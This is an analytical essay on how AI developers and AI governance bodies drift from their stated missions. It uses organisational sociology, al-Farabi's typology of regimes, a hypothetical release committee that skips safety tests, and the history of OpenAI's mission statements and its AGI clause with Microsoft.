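# How institutions that direct AI drift from their stated ends: a classification of the failures

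## Stated ends, operative ends and what counts as drift

Organisations often end up serving something other than the purpose declared in their charter, founding law or mission statement. In 1911 Robert Michels described an early case from his study of Germany's socialist parties and trade unions. Their leaders needed a strong organisation to carry out a radical programme, and he argued that they gradually gave up the programme to protect the organisation. In their 1968 encyclopedia entry *Organizations*, Blau, Perrow and colleagues credit him as a forerunner of much of the later research on organisational goals.

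The same thing can happen to the institutions that direct artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these are AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. Others are governance bodies: regulators, government institutes and international forums that oversee AI. Nearly all of them state a large public purpose.

An institution's stated end is the purpose it declares in its charter, mission statement, founding law or public commitments. Its operative end is the purpose its decisions and spending actually serve. Drift is a lasting gap between the two, whether or not anyone intended it. One bad year is not drift, and neither is failure at a goal people are honestly working toward.

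### Official and operative goals

The distinction comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), he complained that most researchers who mentioned goals had taken official statements at face value. He defined official goals as the general purposes an organisation puts forth in its charter, annual reports and public statements, and called them "purposely vague and general". A hospital may declare that it exists for patient care, teaching and research, and everyone connected with it can agree while still fighting over whether next year's money should pay for a clinic for the poor or a laboratory. Whoever wins that fight sets the hospital's operative goals, which a researcher has to look for in its operating policies.

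Perrow also proposed a way to predict an organisation's operative ends. Every organisation has to raise capital, win acceptance as legitimate, assemble skills and coordinate its members' work. Which of these tasks is most critical depends on the organisation's technology and its stage of growth. The group that can perform the critical task gains power, and its interests then limit what the organisation will pursue. In a young hospital that needs money and local standing, the trustees are likely to hold power. Doctors take over as medicine grows more technical, and administrators take over once the work of many specialists has to be coordinated.

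Perrow studied one general hospital as control passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators, and summarised the study in his part of the entry by Blau and colleagues. The hospital's official statements changed only gradually and did not reveal most of the changes in its policies. It had concentrated on poor Jewish patients but came to serve middle-class ones, both Jewish and gentile. Research grew at the expense of teaching. The hospital also started programmes that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, something it had previously avoided.

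Budgets are the obvious place to look for an institution's operative ends. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr 1995, updating a 1975 article) adopts Perrow's distinction and points out that operative goals specify where the money will come from and which other goals will go without. Candidates for office avoid stating operative goals for this reason. A candidate can say "All Americans are entitled to health care" without offending anyone, but naming the tax that would pay for it would offend some voters.

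Pay and promotion are a second kind of evidence. Kerr observed that universities hope professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. In his clearest example, an insurance company gave "outstanding" employees a raise of 5 percent and nearly everyone else 4 percent. An employee who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole raise. Because excellent work earned only one extra percentage point and reliable attendance earned four or five, the company got attendance.

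A pay scale is better evidence of what an organisation encourages than of what its members do. Kerr also cites Broward County in Florida, where court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding the same person competent. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fees clearly favoured that verdict, but their effect is unclear because nobody knows how many of the 598 people really were incapacitated. People also do some things well without any reward, as Kerr grants.

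Decisions made under pressure are probably the best evidence of an organisation's operative ends. An organisation with money to spare can pursue several goals without ranking them, but it has to rank them when money or members run short. Perrow compares two American associations in decline. The Townsend organisation had campaigned for old-age pensions, and as its support fell away its leaders accepted a shift from political action to recreation. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had won national prohibition and soon lost it, could have revived its broader welfare work. It kept its ideological purity instead, and Perrow thought it appeared to be dying as a result. Before the crisis, an observer could hardly have told which association would put its cause ahead of its own survival.

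All three kinds of evidence are useful because they show what people chose when the stated end conflicted with something else they wanted. Results alone are a poor guide. A health ministry's failure to stop an epidemic does not show that its purpose was to let the epidemic spread, and a critic who infers purposes from outcomes alone cannot tell incompetence from drift.

Even then, Perrow acknowledged, almost any end is also a means to some further end, so what a researcher labels "the goal" depends partly on where in the chain the researcher starts. He thought this problem nearly insuperable for the analysis of goals. It is less serious for a study of drift, which can start from the purpose the institution declared, but the best-known case of a change of purpose shows that it remains.

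### When a change of purpose is legitimate

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to mail dimes to the White House, and a great many did, according to the history published by the March of Dimes, the foundation's name since 1979. For the next 17 years the foundation focused on funding vaccine research. On 12 April 1955 its head, Basil O'Connor, announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine had succeeded. With polio about to disappear, the foundation, which now had a famous name and many volunteers, took up arthritis and birth defects.

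Sociologists call this goal succession, in which an organisation reaches its goal, or loses it to events, and adopts another. Peter Blau argued that an organisation which attains its objectives has to find new ones to give its members a reason to take part and to justify its own existence. David Sills studied the polio foundation shortly before its victory, when it had not yet changed course. In his 1957 book he predicted that it would adjust successfully, because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose association. Ten years later, in his half of Banton and Sills, *Voluntary Associations*, he reported that it was still a successful health charity, now working on birth defects. His forecast was good, but it is hard to generalise from because organisations rarely attain their objectives in any clear-cut sense, as Sills noted, and few researchers have been able to study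 what happens when they do.

The foundation arguably drifted. A witness in an oral history held by Columbia University recalled that when reporters asked O'Connor in April 1955 what the foundation would do next, he called mental health the country's greatest single problem and said they were considering that field. He then chose arthritis and birth defects instead, and the witness did not know why. O'Connor seems to have decided that the foundation would continue before he decided what it was for. Perrow drew the general point from the same case that if the goal all along was to conserve the organisation, or to maintain its executives' prestige and power, then polio was only a means to that goal, which the foundation replaced in 1955.

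The case against counting this as drift is stronger, at least on the definition used here, because the change was public. Everyone knew about the vaccine, and people who gave money in the 1960s could know that it would go towards birth defects. The stated end changed along with the operative end, so no lasting gap opened between them. This is much closer to an announced revision, meaning an open, argued change of end or commitment by those entitled to make it. O'Connor may well have wanted above all to keep his foundation alive. A wish to survive is a reason to watch an organisation closely, but it does not mean the change was concealed.

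Gradual changes are harder to judge. The Young Men's Christian Association first aimed to improve the spiritual, mental and social condition of young men. As society grew more secular, it moved towards athletics and social activities, did less evangelism, and admitted boys, women and non-Protestants. Banton and Sills list it among the organisations that adapted successfully, but an evangelical founder might have called the same changes drift. When a change takes decades, nobody may ever have to propose it, defend it and put it to a vote.

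Sills also reports that critics have objected to the whole literature on organisational drift on the grounds that the new goals may be better than the old. This is sometimes true, so drift need not leave the world worse off. But it always harms people who relied on the stated end. Because of that end, donors gave money, employees accepted lower pay, and legislators granted powers or held back from regulating. If the operative end has changed and nobody has told them, they are supporting something they did not agree to support.

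### AI developers and governance bodies

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". According to its *About* page, artificial general intelligence means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and the company will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve this outcome. Fortune (2026) set out the different wording of earlier versions of the mission, along with OpenAI's reply that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by OpenAI's leaders dated 30 November 2026, added a "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control. The mission and this belief are now both public commitments to which outsiders can hold the company.

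Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. These statements are nearly interchangeable, but the organizations' legal forms differ more.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a stronger duty, which is to advance the mission and consider the broader interests of all stakeholders. Directors have much more discretion if they must only balance a purpose against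 profit than if they must advance it. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation provides a further safeguard, since it appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them at any time. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation, and its directors have no comparable duty to Google DeepMind's mission.

Developers also make narrower promises in safety frameworks. These published policies state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Because a framework ties a particular finding to a particular response, outsiders can check whether the developer follows it, which they cannot do with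 a promise to benefit humanity.

Governance bodies get their ends from others. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its declared task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described its job as being industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them. The European Commission established the EU AI Office in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, to supervise the most general-purpose models under it, and to promote trustworthy AI.

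Ministers created the British and American institutes by executive decision, without a statute, and a later minister could redirect them in the same way. Changing the EU office's duties under the AI Act requires new legislation. An announced revision is therefore much easier to make in London or Washington than in Brussels, and either institute's name or task may be changed openly but with very little argument.

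### Why the cause of a drift matters

Suppose a developer whose stated end is safety releases a model without the tests it promised. On the day of the release, an outside observer could not tell which of three failures had occurred. The managers may have been unable to say what a sufficient test would be, which is ignorance of ends. They may have believed that a quick release served safety when it mainly served sales, which is pursuit of wrong ends. Or they may have understood the promise and broken it anyway, which is knowing deviation.

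Managers who do not know what would count as success need a clearer charter or a more exact framework. A clearer charter will not help managers who already understand the charter but have mistaken one end for another. They need evidence that they are wrong, and probably different rewards.

Kerr met this problem in his work on reward systems. He expected most managers to be surprised when they examined what their firms were really rewarding, and for them that examination goes a long way towards fixing the problem. But he also listed hypocrisy among his four causes, where the person handing out the rewards was getting the behaviour he wanted all along. His example is judges who campaign on being tough on crime while knowingly relying on money that comes largely from defence attorneys.

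Clear wording can still help in such a case. The sociologist Reinhard Bendix, whom Banton and Sills quote, argued that an organised minority can make its own idea of success prevail for as long as everyone else disagrees about what success means. A more exact charter gives members, donors and courts a standard they can agree on when they accuse the leadership of departing from it. They also need the power to act. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit and purpose, so the public that the company has promised to benefit has no right to enforce that duty.

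## Three ways to fail an end, and how to tell them apart

These failures can be divided into ignorance, error and knowing wrongdoing, as al-Farabi, a philosopher of the tenth-century Islamic world, did for political communities. He believed that every society has the same natural end, to guide its members towards true happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Farabi's Philosophy of Society and Religion*, this meant the perfection of human reason, and he associated it with an afterlife of purely intellectual pleasure. He called a regime virtuous if its people knew this end and worked together to reach it.

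### Ignorant, erring and wicked regimes

Al-Farabi sorted all other regimes by what their citizens know, as Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Fārābī vi. Political Philosophy* explains. Citizens of an ignorant regime have never had the chance to learn what true happiness is. Citizens of an erring regime have false opinions about it. Citizens of a wicked regime hold the same views as virtuous citizens but let their desires draw them to something lower.

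A wicked regime is possible only if people can know what is good and still act against it. Socrates thought they could not, and Khalidi (2003), in *Al-Fārābī on the Democratic City*, points out that al-Farabi must have rejected this view. If Socrates was right, anyone who acts against an institution's charter has misunderstood it, and the remedy is always to explain it better.

Regimes that miss true happiness pursue one of six lower ends: the bare necessities of life, wealth, pleasure, honour, domination over others, or the freedom to do as one likes. The list applies fairly well to organisations, which can come to exist for their own survival, revenue, their members' comfort, prestige, power over rivals, or freedom from supervision. The leaders of a laboratory may care more about being first to a discovery than about profit, the motive that critics of companies usually suspect first. A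 regulator's staff may mostly want a quiet life. The universities Kerr described, which reward research over teaching, probably seek honour more than income.

Some erring regimes are wrong from the start, because the founder was "under an illusion that he was receiving revelations" and passed his delusions on. The others began as virtuous regimes and later took in false views and practices. Al-Farabi says less about how this corruption happens. In his *Enumeration of the Sciences*, which Charles Butterworth translated in *Selected aphorisms and other texts*, he wrote that a virtuous city stays virtuous only if equally qualified kings succeed one another without a break. He also wrote that listing the causes of corruption and its remedies is part of political science, but he did not go on to list them. Plato had described a virtuous city decaying by stages into tyranny, but Khalidi finds no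 such process in al-Farabi's account of imperfect cities.

It is also unclear who is in error in an erring regime. On Khalidi's reading of the *Political Regime*, another of al-Farabi's works, the rulers deceive the citizens, so the rulers are immoral and only the people are ignorant. But in the *Book of Religion*, al-Farabi distinguishes two kinds of ruler. The errant ruler sincerely believes that he is wise and virtuous, and his subjects believe it too. The deceptive ruler lets his subjects believe this of him while using them to get wealth, honour or some other lower good. The subjects cannot tell which ruler they have, because both claim to lead them to true happiness. Outsiders have the same trouble with institutions, so a useful test has to be based on what the people in charge believed.

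### When the standard is a charter

Al-Farabi measured every society against true happiness, whether or not its members had heard of it, so he would have classed a city devoted to wealth as ignorant. Drift is measured against a narrower standard, the institution's charter, which applies only to the institution that adopted it. By this standard, a company that promises its shareholders profits and delivers them has not drifted, even if it sells cigarettes. An institution can therefore follow its charter and still do great harm. The advantage of the narrower standard is that people who disagree about what is good can agree on whether an institution did what it promised.

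Ignorance also takes a different form among directors. Al-Farabi's ignorant citizens had never come across the true end, but any director can read a charter. Directors may not know what would violate it. They can approve of a sentence about benefiting humanity and repeat it for years without considering which decision it would forbid.

Finally, people can amend a charter but not true happiness. Al-Farabi considered who may change the laws that lead to it. In the *Book of Religion (Kitāb al-Milla)*, which Mohamad Mahdi Davar and Mohammad Fakih translated again in 2026, he allowed a successor with all the founder's qualities to change the founder's laws. Even if the founder made no mistake, the successor may change them when times have changed and the founder, if present, would have done the same. A successor without those qualities must leave the laws as they are and may only infer from them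 how to handle cases the founder did not foresee.

A modern board that can amend a charter is roughly like the fully qualified successor, and a manager who applies the charter is like the lesser one. The manager may have to interpret the charter, and can change a great deal while claiming only to interpret it.

According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Al-Farabi held that ordinary citizens should regard the laws as fixed, and that a ruler who changed them had to take great care not to disturb the citizens' faith in them. But a modern institution has to be open about a change, because its supporters need to hear of it in time to withdraw.

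### Four questions

With these adjustments, al-Farabi's division becomes a test that an investigator can apply to a decision:

1. Can the people who decide say what failure would look like?
2. Does the end they act on match the charter?
3. If it does not match, did they know?
4. Did the people entitled to change the end announce the change?

If the answer to the first question is no, this points to ignorance of ends. If the deciders had not noticed a mismatch, the failure is pursuit of a wrong end. If they knew about the mismatch, it is a knowing deviation, unless the answer to the fourth question is yes, which makes it an announced revision.

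The best evidence that decision-makers know what failure would look like is a document, written before the decision, naming a result that would have stopped it. Without one, an investigator can ask several decision-makers separately what would count as failure and compare their answers. Past refusals are also evidence. A committee that has approved every proposal for five years may have seen only good ones, but it may also have no standard for a bad one. Answers given after something has gone wrong are much less reliable, because people who ignored a clear standard have a strong reason to say it was vague.

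An investigator can look for the end an institution acts on in its budgets, pay and decisions under pressure, especially where the charter and the suspected end required different choices. A laboratory that releases a safe and profitable model has not shown whether it values safety or profit more. When the two ends conflict, a single decision may be a misjudgement, so several that all favour the same end are much stronger evidence.

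It is harder to establish what managers knew. Al-Farabi's deceptive ruler appears to pursue one purpose while pursuing another, and internal documents can reveal the same split. Managers who are honestly mistaken tend to give each other the same reasons they give the public, while those who know better often give each other different ones. Their files may also contain warnings they never answered. Concealment is further evidence that managers knew, but it is weaker evidence than critics tend to assume, because companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets or on a lawyer's advice.

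People's responses when somebody points out the gap are also evidence. Those who did not know about it are likely to be surprised and then to fix it or argue about the facts, while those who knew are more likely to ask who disclosed it. Sincere people can be defensive too, so what they do over the following months is better evidence than their first reaction. If they have seen the gap clearly, have no answer to it and carry on as before under the same charter, their later decisions are knowing deviations even if the earlier ones were mistakes.

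To decide whether a revision was announced, the investigator mostly needs to know who had the power to amend the charter, when they used it, and whether they gave reasons. Neither a press officer's statement nor a silent edit to a web page counts. An announcement is also not retroactive. If a board reveals in June a change that its managers made in January, the institution was drifting from January to June.

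### One release under three sets of facts

The developer in the earlier example, which releases a model without its promised tests, could be a laboratory whose charter commits it to developing AI safely for the public's benefit. Its safety framework lists five tests that it will finish before releasing any model, including one that checks whether the model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. The laboratory releases a new model after finishing three. Its press release mentions "extensive testing" but not how many tests were left.

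Suppose an investigator obtains the minutes of the release committee and finds that the framework lists the tests but not the results that would block a release. One member thought the tests were meant to find faults that engineers could repair later, and another thought they were for the benefit of regulators. The members give different answers, or none, when asked what finding would have made them wait. The committee skipped the last two tests out of ignorance of ends, since its members had never known what to do with the results.

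Suppose instead that the minutes show the framework sets a clear limit for each test, and every member can state it. The chief executive argues that a careless competitor will release a similar model within weeks, and that the public will be safer if it uses the laboratory's model first. The committee agrees, and its private messages contain the same argument. But the laboratory also hurried its last three releases, each just before the end of a financial quarter, and twice when no competitor was close to releasing a similar model. When an employee puts the dates side by side, the committee members are surprised, and they postpone the next release until its tests are complete. They believed they were serving safety but had been serving sales, so they were pursuing a wrong end.

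In another version, the head of testing writes to the committee that the unfinished weapons test is heading for the limit. The chief executive asks her to raise such things by telephone in future. A committee member replaces the number of completed tests in a draft press release with the word "extensive". After a journalist asks about the missing tests, the first meeting is about finding the journalist's source. This is knowing deviation, because the committee knew what its charter required and kept professing it while acting against it.

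In the version with the careless competitor, the committee members were mistaken about the charter but knowingly broke the framework, for what they took to be a good reason. They had promised five tests and knew that they had finished three. An investigator therefore has to ask the four questions about one commitment at a time, and may get a different answer for each. The answers will often differ when a developer has both a broad mission and a detailed framework, because people who break a specific rule can usually persuade themselves that the mission required it.

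The committee could have avoided the charge of secretly breaking its promise if those with authority over the framework had said before the release that they would finish two tests afterwards, and had explained why. That would have been an announced revision. Outsiders might have thought it a terrible decision, but they could have objected in time.

### Drift as outsiders see it

A different scheme, from Grimes, Williams and Zhao's *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), leaves aside what the deciders knew. It defines mission drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image, which is what they take to be central and distinctive about it. The many changing and conflicting values inside and around an organisation push it into actions that break with its past conduct. Grimes and colleagues sort these actions by how far leaders coordinate them and by whether they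 affect the core of the business model or only its edges.

Coordination depends on how well leaders attend to the conflicting values around them. Whether a change reaches the core depends on how much money the organisation has to spare. An organisation with hardly any must follow whoever funds it, and one with a great deal can afford large experiments, such as America Online's $165 billion purchase of Time Warner. Organisations in between are more likely to leave the core alone.

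Outsiders then judge whether the organisation is being true to itself and whether it is responding to a changing world. On the first, they are more forgiving when the change looks deliberate. Google moved from search into robotics and biotechnology, and Grimes and colleagues argue that people accepted this because it looked like a planned extension. On the second, outsiders give more credit for changes to the organisation's core. Netflix won approval when it began to make its own programmes. Liz Claiborne, a maker of formal clothes for professional women, made only piecemeal changes as offices grew more casual, and its performance declined.

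All of this is theory. Grimes and colleagues chose their examples to fit the model, so the examples illustrate it but cannot show that it is right.

The scheme gives an odd result for the imagined laboratory. Outsiders saw the same press release in every version, so they would have perceived the same amount of drift, perhaps none. If they later learned that the chief executive had personally directed the release, the scheme predicts that they would find it more authentic than if nobody had been in charge. Yet in the version with the closest direction from the top, the committee hid a warning. A definition based on perception cannot count deviations that nobody outside has noticed, which are the ones that people who relied on the charter most need to find out about.

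Grimes and colleagues instead studied how drift affects an organisation's standing and how leaders repair it. They concluded that well-managed drift can be an advantage, but Grimes added in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drifting effectively* (2019) that they do not recommend drift for its own sake.

Their account of how organisations respond to an accusation is still useful to an investigator. They expect leaders to try managing impressions first, and to change how the organisation is run only if that fails. Leaders may play down the action, argue that it fits the existing mission, or restate the mission more broadly so that it covers both the old conduct and the new. Google bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion in 2012, sold most of it for $2.91 billion two years later, and explained that it had mainly wanted the patents. That may well have been true, but a company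 that had tried and failed to become a phone maker could have given the same explanation. An investigator would need documents from 2012 to tell which was the case.

### More than one mission

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object that this model assumes each organisation has a single mission which everyone understands. Most have several. Some keep them in separate units, and others try to combine them. Where the missions are separate, one audience may see a change as faithful and another may see it as drift. Where they are combined, it can be hard to say what would count as drift. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that puts more money into basic research may be neglecting its products or investing in better ones.

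They also think some effects run opposite to the model's predictions. Conflicting values may help an organisation with several missions keep to them, because each mission has a group inside or outside the organisation that will defend it. Outsiders may also punish a deliberate departure more harshly than an accidental one, since it is easier to see and harder to forgive. The paper's example is microfinance, the making of small loans to poor people. The Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus accused several lenders of mission drift after many had become for-profit companies. According to Varendh-Mansson and colleagues, this criticism faded once defenders argued that lenders needed public capital to reach enough poor borrowers. If so, the perceived drift shrank because people accepted an argument, whether or not the lenders had changed what they did, which is a good reason not to define drift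 by perception.

Grimes and colleagues replied in *Beyond hybridity* that their original article had already answered the main criticism and went beyond their critics' assumptions about multiple missions. The original article does start from the premise that organisations face many incompatible values. But it still measures drift against an image that outsiders broadly share, so it does not easily handle the case of two audiences with opposite expectations.

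The objection also applies to the four questions, which refer to "the end" as if each charter contained only one. A public benefit corporation has at least two by law, its public purpose and its shareholders' returns. Profit is therefore one of its stated ends, and an investigator cannot call it drift when the company gives profit slightly more weight this year than last, unless the charter ranks the two. The company would have drifted if one of its stated ends no longer affected decisions, for example if directors mentioned the public purpose in every report but never gave up any money for it. If the directors cannot say how much neglect of the public purpose would be too much, their failure is ignorance of their ends rather than drift.

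### What an organisation knows

Grimes and colleagues suggest that when employees detect drift before outsiders do, it might weaken their attachment to the organisation or lead some of them to blow the whistle, but they leave the question open. This is the hardest case for a test that depends on knowledge. Al-Farabi's deceptive ruler knows a truth that his subjects do not, but in a modern organisation engineers or testers often know that something is wrong while the board that answers for the decision has never heard of it. The 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers had argued against, is a famous example of how hard such cases are to classify.

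An organisation does not know something merely because one of its members does. Otherwise a large company would know nearly everything, and almost all its failures would be knowing ones. Suppose that in the imagined laboratory a tester knows the weapons test is going badly but has never read the framework, while a lawyer knows the framework but has not seen the results. Nobody knows that the laboratory is about to break its promise, even though the two of them together have all the facts.

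Counting only what the board knows is no better, because a company would then look more innocent the more bad news it kept from its board. Directors could protect themselves by not asking about problems, or the chief executive could protect them by withholding information.

A better approach is to ask what the people who made the particular decision knew, and to treat any arrangement that kept facts from them as a decision too. Suppose the head of testing sends a warning to a vice-president, who leaves it out of the summary for the release committee. The committee sincerely puts safety first, and approves the release on the basis of that summary. This is an honest failure, because its members pursued the right end with bad information. The vice-president understood what the framework was for and acted against it, which is knowing deviation. If the committee had earlier told staff to send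 it only good news, that instruction should be classified separately, and the members can hardly plead ignorance of the facts it kept from them.

So one release can contain both an honest failure and a knowing deviation, and calling the whole laboratory wicked or merely mistaken would be misleading. Al-Farabi allowed for something similar in his democratic city, where people live as they please and some parts are virtuous. Khalidi quotes him describing it as many cities, "distinct yet intertwined", with the parts of each scattered among the others.

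An organisation can also fail in different ways at different times. A committee may approve its first hurried release because nobody has worked out what the tests are for, its third because the members have convinced themselves of a theory about competitors, and its fifth while knowing that the theory is false. The institution has drifted over the whole period, but each decision had a different cause and would have needed a different remedy. The three labels therefore fit decisions better than whole organisations.

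## Missions too vague to guide decisions

The imagined release committee could not say what its tests were for. That problem is common in organisations whose ends nobody can observe directly. *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) linked such intangible ends to goal displacement, in which people come to treat a means (such as a rule, a measure or the organisation's survival) as the end. Before that happens, members often still profess the original end but do not know what would count as failing it.

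### How members lose track of an end

An institute that exists to make an AI catastrophe less likely may never learn whether it is working. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year without the institute. A decade without a catastrophe is then about 90 percent likely if the institute has no effect and 95 percent likely if it halves the risk, so such a decade is almost no evidence either way.

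When a mission is vague, staff have to interpret it themselves to decide what to work on. In a laboratory that promises to benefit humanity, a researcher may take this to mean curing diseases, a policy specialist preventing misuse, and a salesperson reaching as many customers as possible. All three can be sincere, and no result will prove any of them wrong, so the interpretation held by whoever controls the budget is likely to prevail.

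Starbuck (1983) argued in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations mostly act without reflection and then construct justifications that mix goals with values, expectations and theories. If so, a vague mission is convenient because it can justify almost anything, but a clearer one would help less than reformers hope, since the mission was not guiding the action. His argument is probably too strong for a decision as deliberate as releasing a major AI model, but it fits the many small decisions that lead up to a release better.

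Staff turnover makes the problem worse. The people who design a procedure usually know why they want it, but someone who joins five years later learns it from a colleague who may never mention the reason. A weekly safety review created to catch one particular danger can become a form with boxes to tick. New employees may fill it in carefully for years without knowing which answer should stop a project.

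Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. In *Goal displacement*, Bohte and Meier (2000) observed that the final social outcomes of a public agency's work are hard to judge, so evaluators often count its outputs instead. They can count inspections much more easily than they can measure how far the agency has protected the environment. The counts give staff feedback again, but only on the number of inspections.

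By this point nobody can show that the institution has failed in its mission. If a critic argues that it has failed humanity and its director disagrees, neither can name a fact that would settle the matter.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

American nonprofits have to describe their mission or main activities on their annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its returns contain dated mission statements. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the statements for 2016 to 2024, of which there are six versions. A clause in these statements is testable if an outsider with access to OpenAI's records could say what would violate it.

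| Tax years | Wording | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole"; stay free of any need to earn a financial return; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible; work as part of a larger community and openly share plans and capabilities | Open sharing, and freedom from the need for a financial return. The other clauses set no standard |
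| 2018–2019 | Drops the larger community and open sharing | Only the financial clause |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole"; "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" | No change |
| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces advancing digital intelligence; "benefits humanity" replaces "most likely to benefit"; OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | The financial clause, and roughly whether OpenAI builds and releases such systems. "Responsibly" and "safe" have no standard |
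| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | No change, since "safely" has no standard either |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | Nothing, unless someone defines the terms |

Open sharing was the easiest promise to check, because anyone could see what OpenAI published, and it was the first one OpenAI gave up. OpenAI came close to announcing the change when it warned in its Charter, an April 2018 statement of principles, that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

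The financial clause lasted until the 2023 tax return. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, which would become debt unless the company turned into a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI plainly needed a financial return by then, so the clause was no longer true, and an outsider could tell. Deleting it made the mission statement more accurate, but also removed the last clause anyone could have used against the board.

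The sentence that remains is very hard to fail. Nobody takes the promise to benefit "all of humanity" to mean every single person, but the sentence does not specify what share of humanity must benefit, or by when.

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission. He argued in Claims Journal that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI is putting its profits ahead of the safety of its products. Under OpenAI's restructuring, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not finances, when they deal with safety and security. But neither the company's mission nor that of the foundation that appoints its directors mentions safety, so he expected it to be hard to hold either board accountable for it. He also doubted that the directors could oversee themselves, because all but one sat on both boards.

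Earlier, when it announced the restructuring, OpenAI wrote that it had reworded its mission and that its main plan was to try to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and share the benefits (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). OpenAI later presented the mission alongside a requirement that powerful systems remain safe and under human control. In a court filing of April 2025, it maintained that it had had "one mission" since December 2015.

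The absence of "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. The Charter had stated the mission without that word since 2018, alongside a commitment to do the research needed to make AGI safe. Only the filings for 2022 and 2023 used "safely", not every earlier filing as Gioino reported, although all of them mentioned safe AI in some form. Ebrahim's point about enforcement still holds. The mission will be of little help if an attorney general ever has to decide whether the directors served it on a question of safety.

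The claim that there has only ever been one mission is harder to accept. Under the 2016 wording, OpenAI could have succeeded by helping the world build safe AI and sharing its plans, without building a general-purpose system. The filings from 2021 to 2023 committed it to building one. A board that took the 2016 wording seriously would sometimes have had to decide differently from one that took the 2021 wording seriously, for example on whether to spend money on a larger model or on safety research for everyone.

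### Who decides what counts as AGI

The short mission depends on how AGI is defined, as did a good deal of Microsoft's money for several years. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, uses almost the same words. The contract became public as a trial exhibit. But when OpenAI announced the deal, it described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one human. A system could meet that description and still be unable to do most paid work, much of which is physical.

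Even the Charter's definition leaves a lot open. "Most" work could mean most hours, most wages or most occupations, and the humans in the comparison could be average workers or the best ones. Other organisations use different definitions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, cites one from 1997 that refers to industrial and military operations. It also cites a 2023 Google DeepMind scale with five levels of AGI, the lowest of which only matches unskilled humans.

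OpenAI's original rule was that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (Fortune, 2024), after which Microsoft would have no licence to the new technology. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, the directors could have cut off their largest investor by declaring that OpenAI had attained it.

In 2023, the two companies then reportedly agreed that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of The Information's report on the agreement. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the agreement added to the Charter's test rather than replacing it. Either way, the only measurable part of the definition concerned returns to investors. OpenAI did not expect to make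 an annual profit until 2029, so on this test AGI could have been many years away even if its models were already outperforming most workers.

The terms changed again in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel had done so. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032 regardless. The panel was an improvement, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and should not have been the only judge of it. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or the standard they would apply.

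In February 2026 Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. The companies replaced the terms two months later. Under the new agreement, which OpenAI announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect.

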